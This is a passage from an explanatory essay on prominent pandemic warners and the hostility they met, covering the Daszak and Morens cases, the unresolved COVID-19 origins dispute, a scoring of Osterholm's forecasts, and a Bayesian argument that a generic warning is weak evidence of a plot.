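In September 2021, a group of amateur investigators called DRASTIC published a leaked proposal that EcoHealth had sent in March 2018 to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. EcoHealth wanted about $14 million for a project called DEFUSE, whose partners included Shi and Baric. They planned to find dangerous bat coronaviruses and develop a way to vaccinate the bats in their caves. They also planned to alter some viruses in the laboratory, in one case by adding a small feature that can help a coronavirus enter human cells. Unlike its closest known relatives, SARS-CoV-2 has such a feature.

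DARPA turned the proposal down, partly because the applicants had not properly addressed the risks of gain-of-function work. In a comment on a draft that US Right to Know released in 2023, Daszak wrote that he wanted to stress the American side of the project to make DARPA comfortable, and that much of the testing could later take place in Wuhan. Baric noted that Chinese laboratories might handle these viruses at a lower safety level than American ones and that American researchers would "likely freak out".

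Daszak's defenders reply that DARPA never funded the project, that the proposal assigned the engineering to Baric's laboratory in North Carolina, and that scientists often propose work they never do. Similar viruses have acquired the same kind of feature naturally. Still, the proposal shows that people close to the Wuhan institute had thought of making a virus with this unusual feature less than two years before one appeared in the same city. Daszak had not mentioned the proposal during his work on the origins question, which made the leak much more damaging.

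### Debarment

Daszak testified to the House subcommittee on 1 May 2024. Democrats criticized him almost as severely as Republicans did, although the investigation had otherwise divided along party lines. Later that month the health department suspended EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding, citing the late report, poor supervision of the Wuhan work and EcoHealth's failure to supply the institute's laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth dismissed Daszak in January 2025. Later that month, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department barred both from federal funding for five years. EcoHealth and Daszak had denied wrongdoing. The department had barred the Wuhan institute for ten years in 2023.

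The officials who barred EcoHealth found that it had broken the terms of its grants, not that it had caused the pandemic, a broader charge that would be much harder to prove.

### The Morens case

David Morens, a friend of Daszak's, was a senior adviser to Fauci at NIAID from 2006 to 2022. House investigators found emails in which he discussed avoiding the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. In February 2021, he wrote that he had learned from "our foia lady here how to make emails disappear", according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The investigators also found an email in which Fauci's chief of staff spelled EcoHealth's name "Ec~Health", apparently so that a search for the name would miss it. Morens told Congress that he had not used his private account to evade the law, according to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal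 COVID-19 research records* (2026).

Prosecutors announced five charges against Morens on 28 April 2026. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in *Former Senior NIAID Official Indicted for Concealing Federal Records During COVID-19 Pandemic* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland) that Morens and others had tried "to suppress alternative theories" about the virus's origin. On 18 August Morens pleaded guilty to one charge, conspiracy to commit offences and to defraud the United States.

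*Former Senior NIAID Official Pleads Guilty*, in Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge, gives the Justice Department's account of the plea. After NIH ended the bat coronavirus grant, Morens and a second man promised to help its holder get it back and to counter the idea that the COVID-19 virus had leaked from a laboratory. All three agreed in writing to use Morens's Gmail account so that the public could not obtain their messages. They used it to share nonpublic NIH information, edit the grant holder's letters to NIH's leaders, and pass information informally to a senior NIAID official. A Miami Herald column identifies that official as Fauci, whom prosecutors did not charge in the case.

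Morens also admitted to conspiring with the grant holder over illegal gratuities. The grant holder sent wine to Morens's home to thank him for his "behind-the-scenes shenanigans". Prosecutors say Morens then looked for something he could do in his official role to "deserve" the wine, and chose to write a commentary in a leading medical journal arguing that the virus had a natural origin. The grant holder also suggested future meals at Michelin-starred restaurants.

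Prosecutors did not name the other two men or charge them in the indictment. A Politico analysis cited by NOTUS identified them as Daszak and Gerald Keusch, a retired Boston University professor who once worked at NIH.

Some critics see the case as political. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a far-left outlet, called the prosecution a vendetta over informal emails and two bottles of wine, and pointed out that the original charges carried up to 51 years in prison for a man of 78. Axios' *Trump admin revives COVID origins debate with indictment* (2026) noted that the case could give Republicans a talking point before the midterm elections. The objection to the possible sentence is weaker now, because Morens's plea reduced the maximum to five years and courts usually impose less. Robert Fisher, a Boston lawyer uninvolved in the case, told NPR that the charges looked solid. The administration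 may well have had political reasons for pursuing Morens, but he has admitted to the conspiracy.

### Where the origins dispute stands

No investigation has settled where the virus came from. Many researchers think the available evidence favours a natural origin, NPR reported in August 2026. Much of their case concerns the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild mammals. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Arizona, and his colleagues mapped the homes of patients known to have fallen ill in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Swabs from stalls there contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and spread it. The earlier SARS virus had also reached people through the wildlife trade.

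But nobody has found an infected animal. Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020, and the live wild mammals were gone before scientists could test them. Doctors also looked for early cases partly by asking about the market, which may have made the cluster look larger than it was. An infected visitor could also have brought the virus there.

People who suspect a laboratory accident point out that the closest known relatives of the virus live in bats more than 1,000 kilometres away, in Yunnan and Laos, while Shi's team brought samples from Yunnan to Wuhan. Her laboratory did some of its coronavirus work at a safety level that many foreign experts consider too low. The institute took its database of viruses offline in September 2019, which Shi attributed to hacking attempts. A similar accident had happened in 2004, when researchers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS and set off a small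 outbreak that killed one person.

The main gap in this case is that nobody has shown that the institute had SARS-CoV-2, or anything close enough to become it, before the outbreak. The most similar virus it is known to have held differs from SARS-CoV-2 by about 4%, or roughly 1,200 of the genome's 30,000 letters, a difference that would normally take decades to evolve. But the institute could have had other viruses that it never published. An accident also would not require engineering, because a researcher could have caught a natural virus from a sample or in a cave.

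Both explanations of the virus's origin require a coincidence. If the virus came from an animal, it happened to emerge in a city with one of the world's leading laboratories for viruses of its kind. If it came from the laboratory, the first large cluster happened to form around one of the few places in Wuhan that sold the animals scientists would suspect as a source. How improbable each coincidence is depends on how many early cases doctors missed, which nobody knows.

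| Who made the assessment | Date | More likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other US agencies | 2021, unchanged in 2023 | Natural | Low |
| FBI | 2021 | Laboratory accident | Moderate |
| US Department of Energy | 2023 | Laboratory accident | Low |
| CIA | January 2025 | Research-related | Low |
| Germany's foreign intelligence service | 2020, reported in 2025 | Laboratory accident | 80–95% |
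| WHO's expert group on origins | June 2025 | Natural, with other explanations still open | Not given |

Low confidence means that an American intelligence agency's information is thin or unreliable, or that its analysts cannot draw firm conclusions from it. The CIA said both explanations remained plausible even as it changed its position. Counting the agencies on each side does not help much, because they share much of the same intelligence. In 2023 nearly all the American agencies judged that nobody had genetically engineered the virus.

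WHO's experts said they could neither properly investigate a possible laboratory accident nor rule one out. China had not given them hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories.

### An accusation that evidence could test

These missing records make Daszak's case different from Gates's. No document could satisfy someone who believes that Gates secretly planned the pandemic, since that person can always suppose he hid the real plan. The suspicion about the Wuhan research is more specific, and laboratory notebooks, freezer inventories and stored blood samples from the staff could strengthen or weaken it considerably. Many people in both parties also share it. In a YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans, including a narrow majority of Democrats,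 thought the virus had probably or definitely come from a laboratory in China.

The concealment is weak evidence of a leak. Daszak and Morens had grants, careers and a friendship to protect whether or not the virus came from the Wuhan institute, and neither man could have known everything that had happened there. China's secrecy is also ambiguous. A laboratory accident would have embarrassed its government, but so would an outbreak from the wildlife trade, which it had failed to control after SARS, and it has withheld information about both possibilities.

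The concealment did harm either way. It kept facts from people while they were forming their views, and when the facts came out, honest arguments for a natural origin looked like part of a cover-up. Worobey's maps do not depend on anything Daszak or Morens said, but a reader who learns that one commentary in favour of a natural origin followed a gift of wine has reason to wonder about the others. If Daszak had declared his links to Wuhan in February 2020 and published the DARPA proposal himself, he would still have faced suspicion, but his critics would have had much less to use against him.

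### What the backlash cost

Daszak's supporters argue that politicians punished useful research for a disaster it may have had nothing to do with, and they have some good evidence. NIH ended the grant on the president's word, before anyone had investigated. The research had also produced practical results. In 2017 Baric and his colleagues showed that remdesivir, an antiviral drug, worked against SARS, MERS and bat coronaviruses in the laboratory. That gave doctors an early candidate to test on COVID-19 patients, although the drug's benefit turned out to be modest.

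The pressure has since spread to work unconnected to Wuhan. NIAID staff were ordered to remove references to biodefence and pandemic preparedness from its website, according to *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*, from CIDRAP, the centre that Osterholm directs. Experts told CIDRAP that the move would hobble the country's response to future outbreaks. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told NPR that prosecuting scientists is "a classic authoritarian tactic", but would not comment on Morens or Fauci specifically.

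The defence is weaker on whether the research could have done what its supporters promised. Years of sampling in southern China did not turn up the direct ancestor of SARS-CoV-2, and it was doctors treating patients in Wuhan who noticed the new disease. Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen had predicted roughly this in 2018. But the grant paid for several kinds of work, including altering viruses in a laboratory, which might start a pandemic, and testing villagers' blood for signs of infection, which cannot. NIH could have stopped the riskier experiments and kept the blood tests, but it cancelled both in April 2020.

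## Michael Osterholm and other warners who kept posts and audiences

Michael Osterholm warned of a pandemic for as long as almost anyone, and he still directs the University of Minnesota research centre he directed before COVID-19. In June 2005 CIDRAP News announced that he and Anthony Fauci would appear together at a Washington press briefing on the next pandemic. In 2026 a Senate committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America gave Osterholm the Anthony Fauci Courage in Leadership Award.

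### From bird flu to Joe Rogan

Osterholm worked for the Minnesota health department for 24 years before he became a national figure, and he served administrations of both parties. In 2002 Tommy Thompson, George W. Bush's health secretary, appointed Osterholm to represent him on the team that ran the CDC while it had no permanent director, according to the University of Minnesota's *Michael Osterholm, PhD, MPH*. He was a science envoy for the State Department in 2018 and 2019, under Trump. In November 2020 Biden named him to the 13-member board that advised on COVID-19 during the transition, according to the World Science Festival's *Michael T Osterholm*.

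Michael Osterholm's 2005 article in *Foreign Affairs* made him well known among people who follow public policy. The television presenter Ted Koppel called it "required reading for all Americans", according to Minnesota Monthly's *The Pandemic Prophecy*. In 2017 Osterholm and Mark Olshaker published *Deadliest Enemy*. One chapter called SARS and MERS a harbinger of things to come, and another described an imagined influenza pandemic starting in China.

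Osterholm was slow to recognise that COVID-19 would become a pandemic. When he first heard of the disease in Wuhan, he thought it was probably a coronavirus and that health workers could stop it as they had stopped SARS, he recalled in MPR News' *Osterholm predicted a pandemic for years* (2025). He changed his mind within weeks, after seeing evidence that people were spreading the virus before they felt ill, and published his warning on 20 January 2020.

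On 10 March, the day before WHO declared a pandemic, Osterholm appeared on the podcast of the comedian Joe Rogan, who later became a prominent sceptic of COVID-19 vaccination. Osterholm told Rogan's audience of millions that people were preparing for a blizzard of two or three days but faced a "coronavirus winter" of months. He said his job was to scare people into their wits rather than out of them.

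### Scoring the forecasts

Osterholm made many forecasts with numbers or dates, so it is possible to check them.

| Date | Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | An influenza pandemic from China could break supply chains | A coronavirus pandemic from China did | Partly right |
| 20 January 2020 | The new virus will cause a pandemic | It did | Right |
| 10 March 2020 | The US could have 480,000 deaths in three to seven months | About 214,000 reported deaths in seven months, 480,000 in eleven | Right scale, too fast |
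| 10 March 2020 | The US could have 48 million hospitalizations in the same period | About 2.4 million by the end of September | Far too high |
| April 2020 | 800,000 US deaths in 18 months | About 20 months | Close |
| September 2020 | More than 200,000 US cases a day by Thanksgiving | Daily reports reached about that level around the holiday | Right |
| January–April 2021 | A new variant will cause the worst US surge so far | Severe surges in a few states only | Wrong |
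| April 2021 | Record global cases within two weeks | A record in mid-April | Right |
| July 2021 | The Delta variant will cause a US surge that summer | About 2,000 deaths a day by September | Right |

Osterholm probably misstated the number of hospitalizations he expected when he spoke on Joe Rogan's podcast. Rev's *Joe Rogan + Michael Osterholm Podcast Transcript on Coronavirus* records him forecasting 96 million cases, 48 million hospitalizations and 480,000 deaths, which would put half of all patients in hospital. Two weeks earlier, James Lawler, a doctor at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, had shown American hospitals a slide with the same numbers of cases and deaths but 4.8 million hospitalizations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Leaked AHA webinar slide shows US hospitals bracing*. Osterholm seems to have used Lawler's estimate and misplaced a decimal point.

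The figure for deaths is harder to check. Within two weeks of the broadcast, states began ordering people to stay at home, which slowed the spread. The actual death toll therefore cannot show whether a forecast of deaths without restrictions was accurate.

Osterholm has remembered his record as better than it was. He said in FOX 9's *Dr. Michael Osterholm reflects on COVID-19 outbreak* that he had predicted on Rogan's show 800,000 deaths in 18 months, and that the country had reached that number on schedule. But in a December 2021 interview with the journalist Peter Bergen, he dated that forecast to April 2020 (Bergen, 2021). He appears to have merged the Rogan appearance with the April forecast. That forecast was still a good one, made when the country had recorded fewer than 70,000 deaths.

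His worst miss came in early 2021. Cases were falling quickly from their January peak, but B.1.1.7, a more contagious variant later called Alpha, was spreading from Britain. On 31 January he told NBC's *Meet the Press* that a "Category 5" storm was coming and that the country would see something it had "not seen yet", as The Hospitalist reported. In PBS's *Michael Osterholm* (2021), an interview broadcast on 19 February, he said he thought the next 14 weeks would be the worst of the pandemic. When asked whether a surge was inevitable, he said, "I believe it is." He calculated that if the United States matched England's peak rate, about 195,000 Americans would be in hospital at once, compared with 130,000 in January, though he did not say it would match exactly.

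The variant became dominant, as he had expected, and Michigan and Minnesota had severe outbreaks. But the national average rose only from about 55,000 cases a day in March to about 70,000 in April, far below January's 250,000, and then fell until June.

Part of the explanation may be that he underestimated the vaccination campaign. He had told PBS that 30 million of the 54 million Americans aged 65 or over would not have had a single dose before April, but about three-quarters of them had received one by early that month. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Michigan was vaccinating people too.

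Osterholm admitted the mistake soon afterwards. On 27 May he said on his podcast that the surge "didn't happen, like many of us thought would" (CIDRAP's *Episode 57*). In CIDRAP's *Episode 60*, on 8 July, he called it his "first real bout with humility" and said he did not know why most of the country had escaped the surge. He then correctly predicted a summer surge from Delta among unvaccinated people, while colleagues were telling reporters to expect an easy summer.

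Three of Osterholm's four main forecasts of an American surge came true between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, if one includes his December forecast of 300,000 cases a day in January. (The country reported that many on one day, though the weekly average peaked lower.) That is a respectable record, but he predicted a worsening every time and was wrong the one time a long lull was coming. His record therefore shows that he took surges seriously earlier than many others did, but it is much weaker evidence of whether he could tell when one was not coming. In November 2021, Twin Cities Business' *Mike Osterholm on Covid's Next Act* quoted him as saying that any statistical model's prediction beyond 30 days was "pixie dust".

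### Where he broke with official advice

Osterholm disagreed with health agencies more often than Fauci did, and sometimes from the opposite side to the agencies' conservative critics.

Osterholm began close to the official position on masks. When Rogan asked him whether it was nonsense for people to walk around in masks and gloves, he said, "Largely, yes." After the CDC recommended cloth face coverings in April 2020, he became one of the best-known doubters of cloth masks within public health. He argued that loose cloth did little to stop the virus because it spread in aerosols, droplets small enough to float in the air. He told Twin Cities Business that anyone who could smell wildfire smoke through a mask could also inhale the virus. He wanted people to wear N95 respirators, which fit tightly and filter fine particles, and he blamed the CDC and WHO for refusing for more than a year to accept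 that aerosols were important.

Osterholm was right about aerosols, and both agencies eventually acknowledged them. The evidence on cloth masks also partly supports him. Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in 600 Bangladeshi villages and found in 2021 that promoting surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by about 11%, while the effect of cloth masks could not be distinguished from zero. But Osterholm overstated his consistency when he told Twin Cities Business that his position had not changed since March 2020. He had told Rogan that people caught the virus simply by breathing, but he did not mention respirators when he answered a question about masks.

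Osterholm's record on lockdowns is less consistent than his later account of it. In 2025 he told MPR News that he had urged a "snow day" approach early on, with people staying home for a few days when hospitals were overwhelmed. He told Twin Cities Business that he had said in 2020 that officials should impose lockdowns only where the virus was spreading fast, because using them elsewhere would turn people against them. But in August 2020 he and Neel Kashkari, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, argued in The New York Times for a strict lockdown of up to six weeks to bring cases down to a level that testing and tracing could control. That November, two days after joining Biden's board, he said the country could lock down for four to six weeks if the government covered people's lost wages. Biden's team distanced itself from the remark, and Osterholm said he had not recommended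 the idea to the board.

He also took an unusual position on vaccines in early 2021, when he wanted an emergency review of whether the country should delay second doses so that as many older people as possible could get a first. He postponed his own second dose, hoping that somebody else's parent or grandparent would get it. American regulators kept to the schedule the manufacturers had tested. Britain did delay second doses, and the longer gap later proved good for immunity. But the urgency of his proposal depended on the surge that never came, and in May he reported that one dose was only about 33% effective against symptomatic Delta, compared with 51% against Alpha.

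His changes of mind on schools were closer to those of other officials. He had strongly supported teaching children in person, then became more cautious when the new variant seemed to infect more of them, according to Mother Jones' *A Top Epidemiologist Explains Why We Can't Let Our Guard Down* (2021). By late 2021 he favoured compulsory vaccination. Republicans who disliked Fauci's advice would have disliked much of Osterholm's too.

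### The hostility he met

Some detractors called Osterholm "Dr. Doom", and the Star Tribune reported in 2021 that others called him "Bad News Mike", although his fans could buy T-shirts reading "What Would Osterholm Do?" He told FOX 9 that colleagues were angry about his early forecasts of deaths and thought them frightening or even irresponsible.

Conservative writers attacked him too. The Federalist's *Biden's Notorious COVID Adviser Is Still Fearmongering About Category 5 Hurricane Pandemic* (2021) complained that he kept making alarming predictions despite a history of failed ones. It quoted his forecasts, from an interview on 4 April, that global cases would reach a record within two weeks and that the United States was only at the beginning of its surge. Only the first came true. The Federalist was right to doubt the American forecast, but it was unfair to accuse him of "fearmongering",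 because he had also correctly predicted the previous autumn's surge.

Osterholm also criticized Trump directly. In May 2020 he and Olshaker accused the White House of "self-congratulatory tweets, mixed messages, and contradictory daily briefings". Trump did not make Osterholm a regular target. Osterholm had no federal office that Trump could threaten, and he did not contradict the president at briefings.

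The retrospective profiles by MPR News and FOX 9 mention no threats against Osterholm, but that is weak evidence that he received none. *Nature* surveyed more than 300 scientists who had given interviews about COVID-19, and 15% said they had received death threats, according to an extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project. Someone as visible as Osterholm could easily have received them too. He differed more clearly from Fauci in facing no subpoena, contempt vote or prolonged campaign by party leaders. Trust in Osterholm was not polled repeatedly over a long period, as trust in Fauci was, so it is unknown whether Republicans turned against him more quietly.

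He was also less open to criticism over the origin of the virus. Unlike Daszak, he had no grant in Wuhan to disclose. Until 2014 he sat on a federal board that oversaw dangerous biological research. In 2021 he told Twin Cities Business that a laboratory leak was "a real concern" but that he had seen nothing to support it.

### The Vaccine Integrity Project and *The Big One*

Osterholm entered a more direct political conflict in 2025, when Kennedy dismissed every member of the committee that had advised the CDC on vaccines since 1964. That spring, Osterholm's centre had set up the Vaccine Integrity Project to review vaccine evidence for doctors, medical organisations and the public. Christy Walton, an heir to the Walmart fortune, gave early funding. CIDRAP reported in October 2026 that the Infectious Diseases Society had cited the project when it gave Osterholm the Fauci award.

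Supporters see the project as a necessary replacement for advice that doctors can no longer trust. Critics could object that a privately funded group has no public mandate to do a federal committee's work. That objection resembles the complaint about Gates's influence over WHO, but the project only publishes reviews, which medical societies can ignore. Osterholm also has a personal stake, since his centre depends on grants and donations and he sells books about pandemics.

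*The Big One*, which he and Olshaker published in 2025, combines an assessment of the response to COVID-19 with a fictional pandemic. In the story, a virus as contagious as COVID-19 and as deadly as SARS or MERS emerges in Somalia, reaches a refugee camp in Kenya and spreads around the world. Osterholm says researchers have already found viruses with both traits in Chinese bats, according to CIDRAP's *In the wake of COVID, Osterholm takes on 'The Big One'*.

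Dillingham, Brooks and Brooks (2026) reviewed *The Big One* in the CDC journal *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. They recommended the book and praised its use of evidence, but noted "some self-biases". Osterholm recalls correct warnings that others dismissed, and he describes his centre's contributions with little if any criticism. His memory of the Rogan interview shows the same tendency. This fault is understandable in someone who was ignored for years. But readers who want to judge his forecasts also need to see the ones he got wrong, and his podcasts from 2021 are a better place to find them.

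### Farrar, Hatchett, Borio and Klain

Jeremy Farrar, a British expert on tropical diseases, directed Wellcome, one of the world's largest medical charities, from 2013 to 2023. In September 2019 an international board that included Farrar and Fauci warned that a fast-moving respiratory pandemic could kill 50 to 80 million people. He advised the British government during COVID-19 and became WHO's chief scientist in 2023.

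Farrar had a lapse like Daszak's. In early February 2020 he privately put the chance of a laboratory origin at about 50%, but later that month he signed the *Lancet* letter dismissing the idea. He has said that new evidence changed his mind, but that evidence could not justify so much certainty. Congressional Republicans and supporters of the laboratory theory criticized him for this and for helping to organize scientists' early discussions of the virus, yet he kept his standing in Britain and at WHO. In August 2026 he announced that he was leaving WHO. He gave no public reason, but colleagues attributed his departure to frustration with its bureaucracy, according to CIDRAP's *Jeremy Farrar to step down from World Health Organization*.

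Richard Hatchett, an American doctor, worked on pandemic planning in the Bush White House. He and his colleagues argued that a severe influenza pandemic would arrive before any vaccine, and that cities should close schools and limit gatherings early. The CDC adopted much of this as guidance in 2007. In 2017 he became head of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccines against diseases that companies neglect. It started with $460 million from the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and several governments. In 2019 Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, complained that CEPI was weakening its commitment to affordable vaccines. CEPI began funding COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020. Hatchett met little public hostility, although he had done more than most of the famous warners to design the measures that people later protested against. He was still running CEPI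 in 2025.

Luciana Borio, the biodefence official on Trump's National Security Council, said at a conference in May 2018 that pandemic influenza was the top threat to health security and that she feared the United States was not ready for it. That week, the White House broke up the council's global health directorate. Borio left government in 2019, and in January 2020 she and Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, called for wider testing in a Wall Street Journal article. Fact-checkers cited her 2018 remarks against Trump in 2020. She later served with Osterholm on Biden's transition board and joined an investment firm. She attracted little public hostility, even though she had criticized the country's readiness while working for Trump.

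Ron Klain, who joined Fauci in warning the new administration at Georgetown in 2017, is the most partisan of the four. He is a lawyer with no medical training, and Republicans criticized him as soon as he took charge of the Ebola response in 2014. In January 2020 he wrote that Trump was not ready for the new virus. Trump's campaign then used against Biden a 2019 warning in which Klain said that the Obama administration did "every possible thing wrong" in the 2009 influenza pandemic and that only luck had prevented mass deaths. Klain later said he meant the slow production of vaccine. He became Biden's chief of staff in 2021 and left in 2023. Republicans attacked him often, but mostly as a powerful Democrat, and few people accused him of planning the pandemic.

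### Christian Drosten in Germany

Christian Drosten, a virologist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, helped identify the SARS virus in 2003. He was more a coronavirus expert than a public warner, but during COVID-19 his role in Germany was similar to Fauci's in America. He advised the government, and a public broadcaster made a popular podcast with him.

In May 2020 *Bild*, Germany's biggest tabloid, attacked Drosten's study of how much virus children carry as grossly wrong. Statisticians had found real weaknesses in the analysis, and his team revised it, but several of the critics *Bild* quoted objected to how the tabloid had used their comments. The German Press Council later reprimanded *Bild*. Drosten also received death threats, and someone sent him a vial of liquid labelled as infected with the virus and told him to drink it.

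Germany's two largest parties were governing together in 2020, and both supported the main restrictions. The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) became the main opponent of the restrictions in parliament, but it won only about 10% of the vote in 2021. Drosten met severe hostility even though the head of government supported him. But he never lost the supporters of any party likely to govern, and he still leads his institute.

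### The cases side by side

The table puts these people beside Gates, Fauci, Daszak and the planners of Event 201. The entries are judgements and simplify a great deal.

| Warner | Fame before 2020 | Power over restrictions | Stake | Open conflict with a party leader | Documented lapses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Worldwide | None directly | His foundation's influence | Trump | Meetings with Epstein | Plot theories; kept his foundation |
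| Fauci | High in medicine | Strong, as adviser | Office and reputation | Trump, then Paul | Mask advice, herd immunity figures | Lost most Republicans' trust; contempt vote |
| Daszak | Low | None | Grants for the viruses he studied | Trump ended his grant | Undisclosed interests, late report | Lost his job and federal funding |
| Event 201 planners | Low | Some, as later advisers | Grants | None | Vague advice on suppressing messages | Careers continued |
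| Osterholm | Moderate | Slight, as adviser | Grants and books | He criticized Trump, with little reply | Failed 2021 forecast | Kept post and audience |
| Farrar | Low outside health | Some, as UK adviser | Wellcome's research funding | None prominent | Signing the *Lancet* letter | WHO post until 2026 |
| Hatchett | Low | Helped write earlier guidance | CEPI's funding | None | None prominent | Kept post |
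| Borio | Low | None after 2019 | Later investment work | None | None prominent | Advisory and private posts |
| Klain | Moderate, in politics | High from 2021 | Party office | Trump's campaign | Loose remark about 2009 | White House chief of staff |
| Drosten | Low outside science | Some, as adviser | Research funding | AfD politicians | Weak statistics in one study | Threats; kept post |

Gates, Fauci and Daszak are included because the hostility they met made news, and most of the others because they met less, so the cases are not a random sample. A fair sample would start with everyone who publicly warned of a pandemic before 2020, including hundreds of little-known scientists, and most of them probably met no organised hostility. The columns also overlap. Fauci had fame, influence, a quarrel with Trump and documented mistakes, so his case alone is not enough to tell which of them caused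 the hostility.

The last column records what happened to people's careers, not whether governments took their advice. Osterholm kept his post for two decades after his 2005 article but did not get the detailed operational plan he had asked for. By 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling the agency that ran a global HIV programme he had helped to create. His podcast had reached 216 episodes by August 2026, but he was advising on vaccines from outside the government. Borio worked at the White House when she gave her warning but could not save the directorate meant to act on it. Farrar and Hatchett had more practical success because they helped to build an organisation with its own money, which could start paying for vaccines in January 2020, before most governments had decided what to do.

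## Why a warning can look like evidence of a plot

Osterholm warned of a pandemic ten years before Gates did and in more detail, but people accused Gates of planning one. They argued that he had predicted the pandemic and gained from it, so he had planned it. This argument sounds sensible partly because detectives also look for a suspect who knew too much and had a motive.

### Testing the argument

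The claim that Gates "predicted it" can mean that he warned of some future pandemic, which he did, or that he planned COVID-19, as his accusers say.

The claim that Gates gained from the pandemic is stronger than his defenders usually admit. In September 2019 the Gates Foundation agreed to invest $55 million in BioNTech, a German company that mostly worked on cancer, to support research on HIV and tuberculosis. Fourteen months later BioNTech and Pfizer announced that their COVID-19 vaccine worked, and BioNTech's shares rose steeply. Gates's fortune grew from $98 billion on Forbes's 2020 list of billionaires to $124 billion on the 2021 list.

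These gains are weak evidence of a plan. A foundation has to use its investment profits for charity, so Gates could not keep the BioNTech money. His own fortune grew during a general rise in share prices. On the same lists, the fortune of Jeff Bezos, who had given no famous warning about pandemics, grew from $113 billion to $177 billion. Nobody could have counted on the rise in share prices, because American shares first lost about a third of their value in five weeks.

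Asking who benefits is still reasonable, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* lists this question among the criteria for believing such a theory. But many people gain from any disaster, as the makers of masks, video-call software and exercise bikes did in 2020. A gain is evidence of guilt only if few other people shared it and the suspect could have expected it.

Gates's actions also have a simpler explanation than that he planned the pandemic. People who work on a danger are more likely than others to warn about it, and they are usually still working on it when it arrives. His foundation had spent years paying for vaccines and disease control, which is enough to explain the talk, the investment and the foundation's part in Event 201.

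### How far a warning should move the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure what a warning is worth:

odds of a plot afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there was a plot ÷ chance of the evidence if there was not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence should change nobody's mind.

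Suppose someone initially thinks there is a one in 10,000 chance that Gates planned the pandemic. The figure is illustrative but generous to his accusers, since historians know of no pandemic in the past century that anyone started on purpose. This person then learns that prominent people had warned of a pandemic. Scientists, officials and intelligence agencies had been giving such warnings for years and would have done so with or without a plot. Because the chance of seeing these warnings was close to 100% either way, the estimate should stay at one in 10,000.

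Suppose an innocent man in Gates's position had a 50% chance of warning the public, and a plotter who wanted to look like a saviour had a 60% chance. A warning is then 1.2 times as likely from a plotter as from an innocent man, so it raises the probability of a plot from 0.010% to 0.012%.

A specific forecast would be much stronger evidence of a plot. Suppose that in 2015 Gates had named a coronavirus, Wuhan and December 2019. Someone guessing might have had one chance in 3 of choosing the right family of viruses, one in 100 of choosing the city and one in 120 of choosing the month from the next ten years, which makes one chance in 36,000 of getting all three right. A plotter's forecast would be correct. If one person in 100 would publish such a forecast, whether plotting or not, the likelihood ratio is 36,000, meaning that a plotter would be 36,000 times as likely as a guesser to publish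 the correct forecast.

| Evidence | Chance if he planned it | Chance if he did not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a plot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic warning, plotter wants to look like a saviour | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.012% |
| Generic warning, plotter prefers silence | 25% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.005% |
| Correct forecast of virus, city and month | 1% | 1 in 3.6 million | 36,000 | 78% |
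| The same forecast, plotter ten times more reluctant to publish | 0.1% | 1 in 3.6 million | 3,600 | 26% |

Readers can use their own numbers, but a generic warning will only slightly raise the probability they assign to a plot, wherever they start. Someone who started at 10% would end at about 12%.

Accusers usually offer many clues, and weak clues can add up. Ten independent clues that each multiply the odds of a plot by 1.2 would together multiply them by about six. But the clues about Gates are not independent, because most of them follow from his foundation's work on infectious disease. A fair count would also include evidence against a plot, such as the foundation's refusal in 2015 to pay for a meeting on pandemics.

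A believer can keep the theory without making any mistake in the arithmetic. Poth and Dolega (2023), in *Bayesian belief protection*, argue that it can be rational to keep a core belief in a conspiracy when other beliefs protect it. For instance, someone who thinks the planners of Event 201 chose Brazil to mislead people will not count it against the plot that the exercise named the wrong continent. But a plot with a deliberate decoy is less probable than a plot with or without one, and every further assumption lowers the probability again.

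### Why a plotter might keep quiet

A plotter has good reasons to say nothing, because a warning draws attention to the person who gives it and, if governments listen, makes the attack less effective. The measures Gates asked for would have made a planned pandemic easier to stop, and better surveillance would have made its source easier to trace.

Some believers reply that plotters reveal their plans in advance, through films, speeches and exercises, so that the public will accept them more easily. They call this "predictive programming". A guilty person can advertise a danger, and some firefighters have started fires so that they could be heroes. But a warning is evidence of a plot only if silence is evidence against one, and believers rarely accept this. George Soros gave no famous warning about a pandemic, yet he appears in many of the same stories.

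### Who believes in a planned pandemic

The argument convinces many people despite these weaknesses, and the best-supported explanation is that they already distrusted the powerful. *Why do people believe COVID-19 conspiracy theories?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 2,023 American adults on 17–19 March 2020, just as the microchip story was starting. Thirty-one percent already agreed that powerful people had purposely created and released the virus as part of a conspiracy. The strongest predictor of this belief was conspiracy thinking, a general tendency to explain major events by secret plots. Rejecting expert and official accounts also predicted it. Education was unrelated to the belief, and political party was only weakly related.

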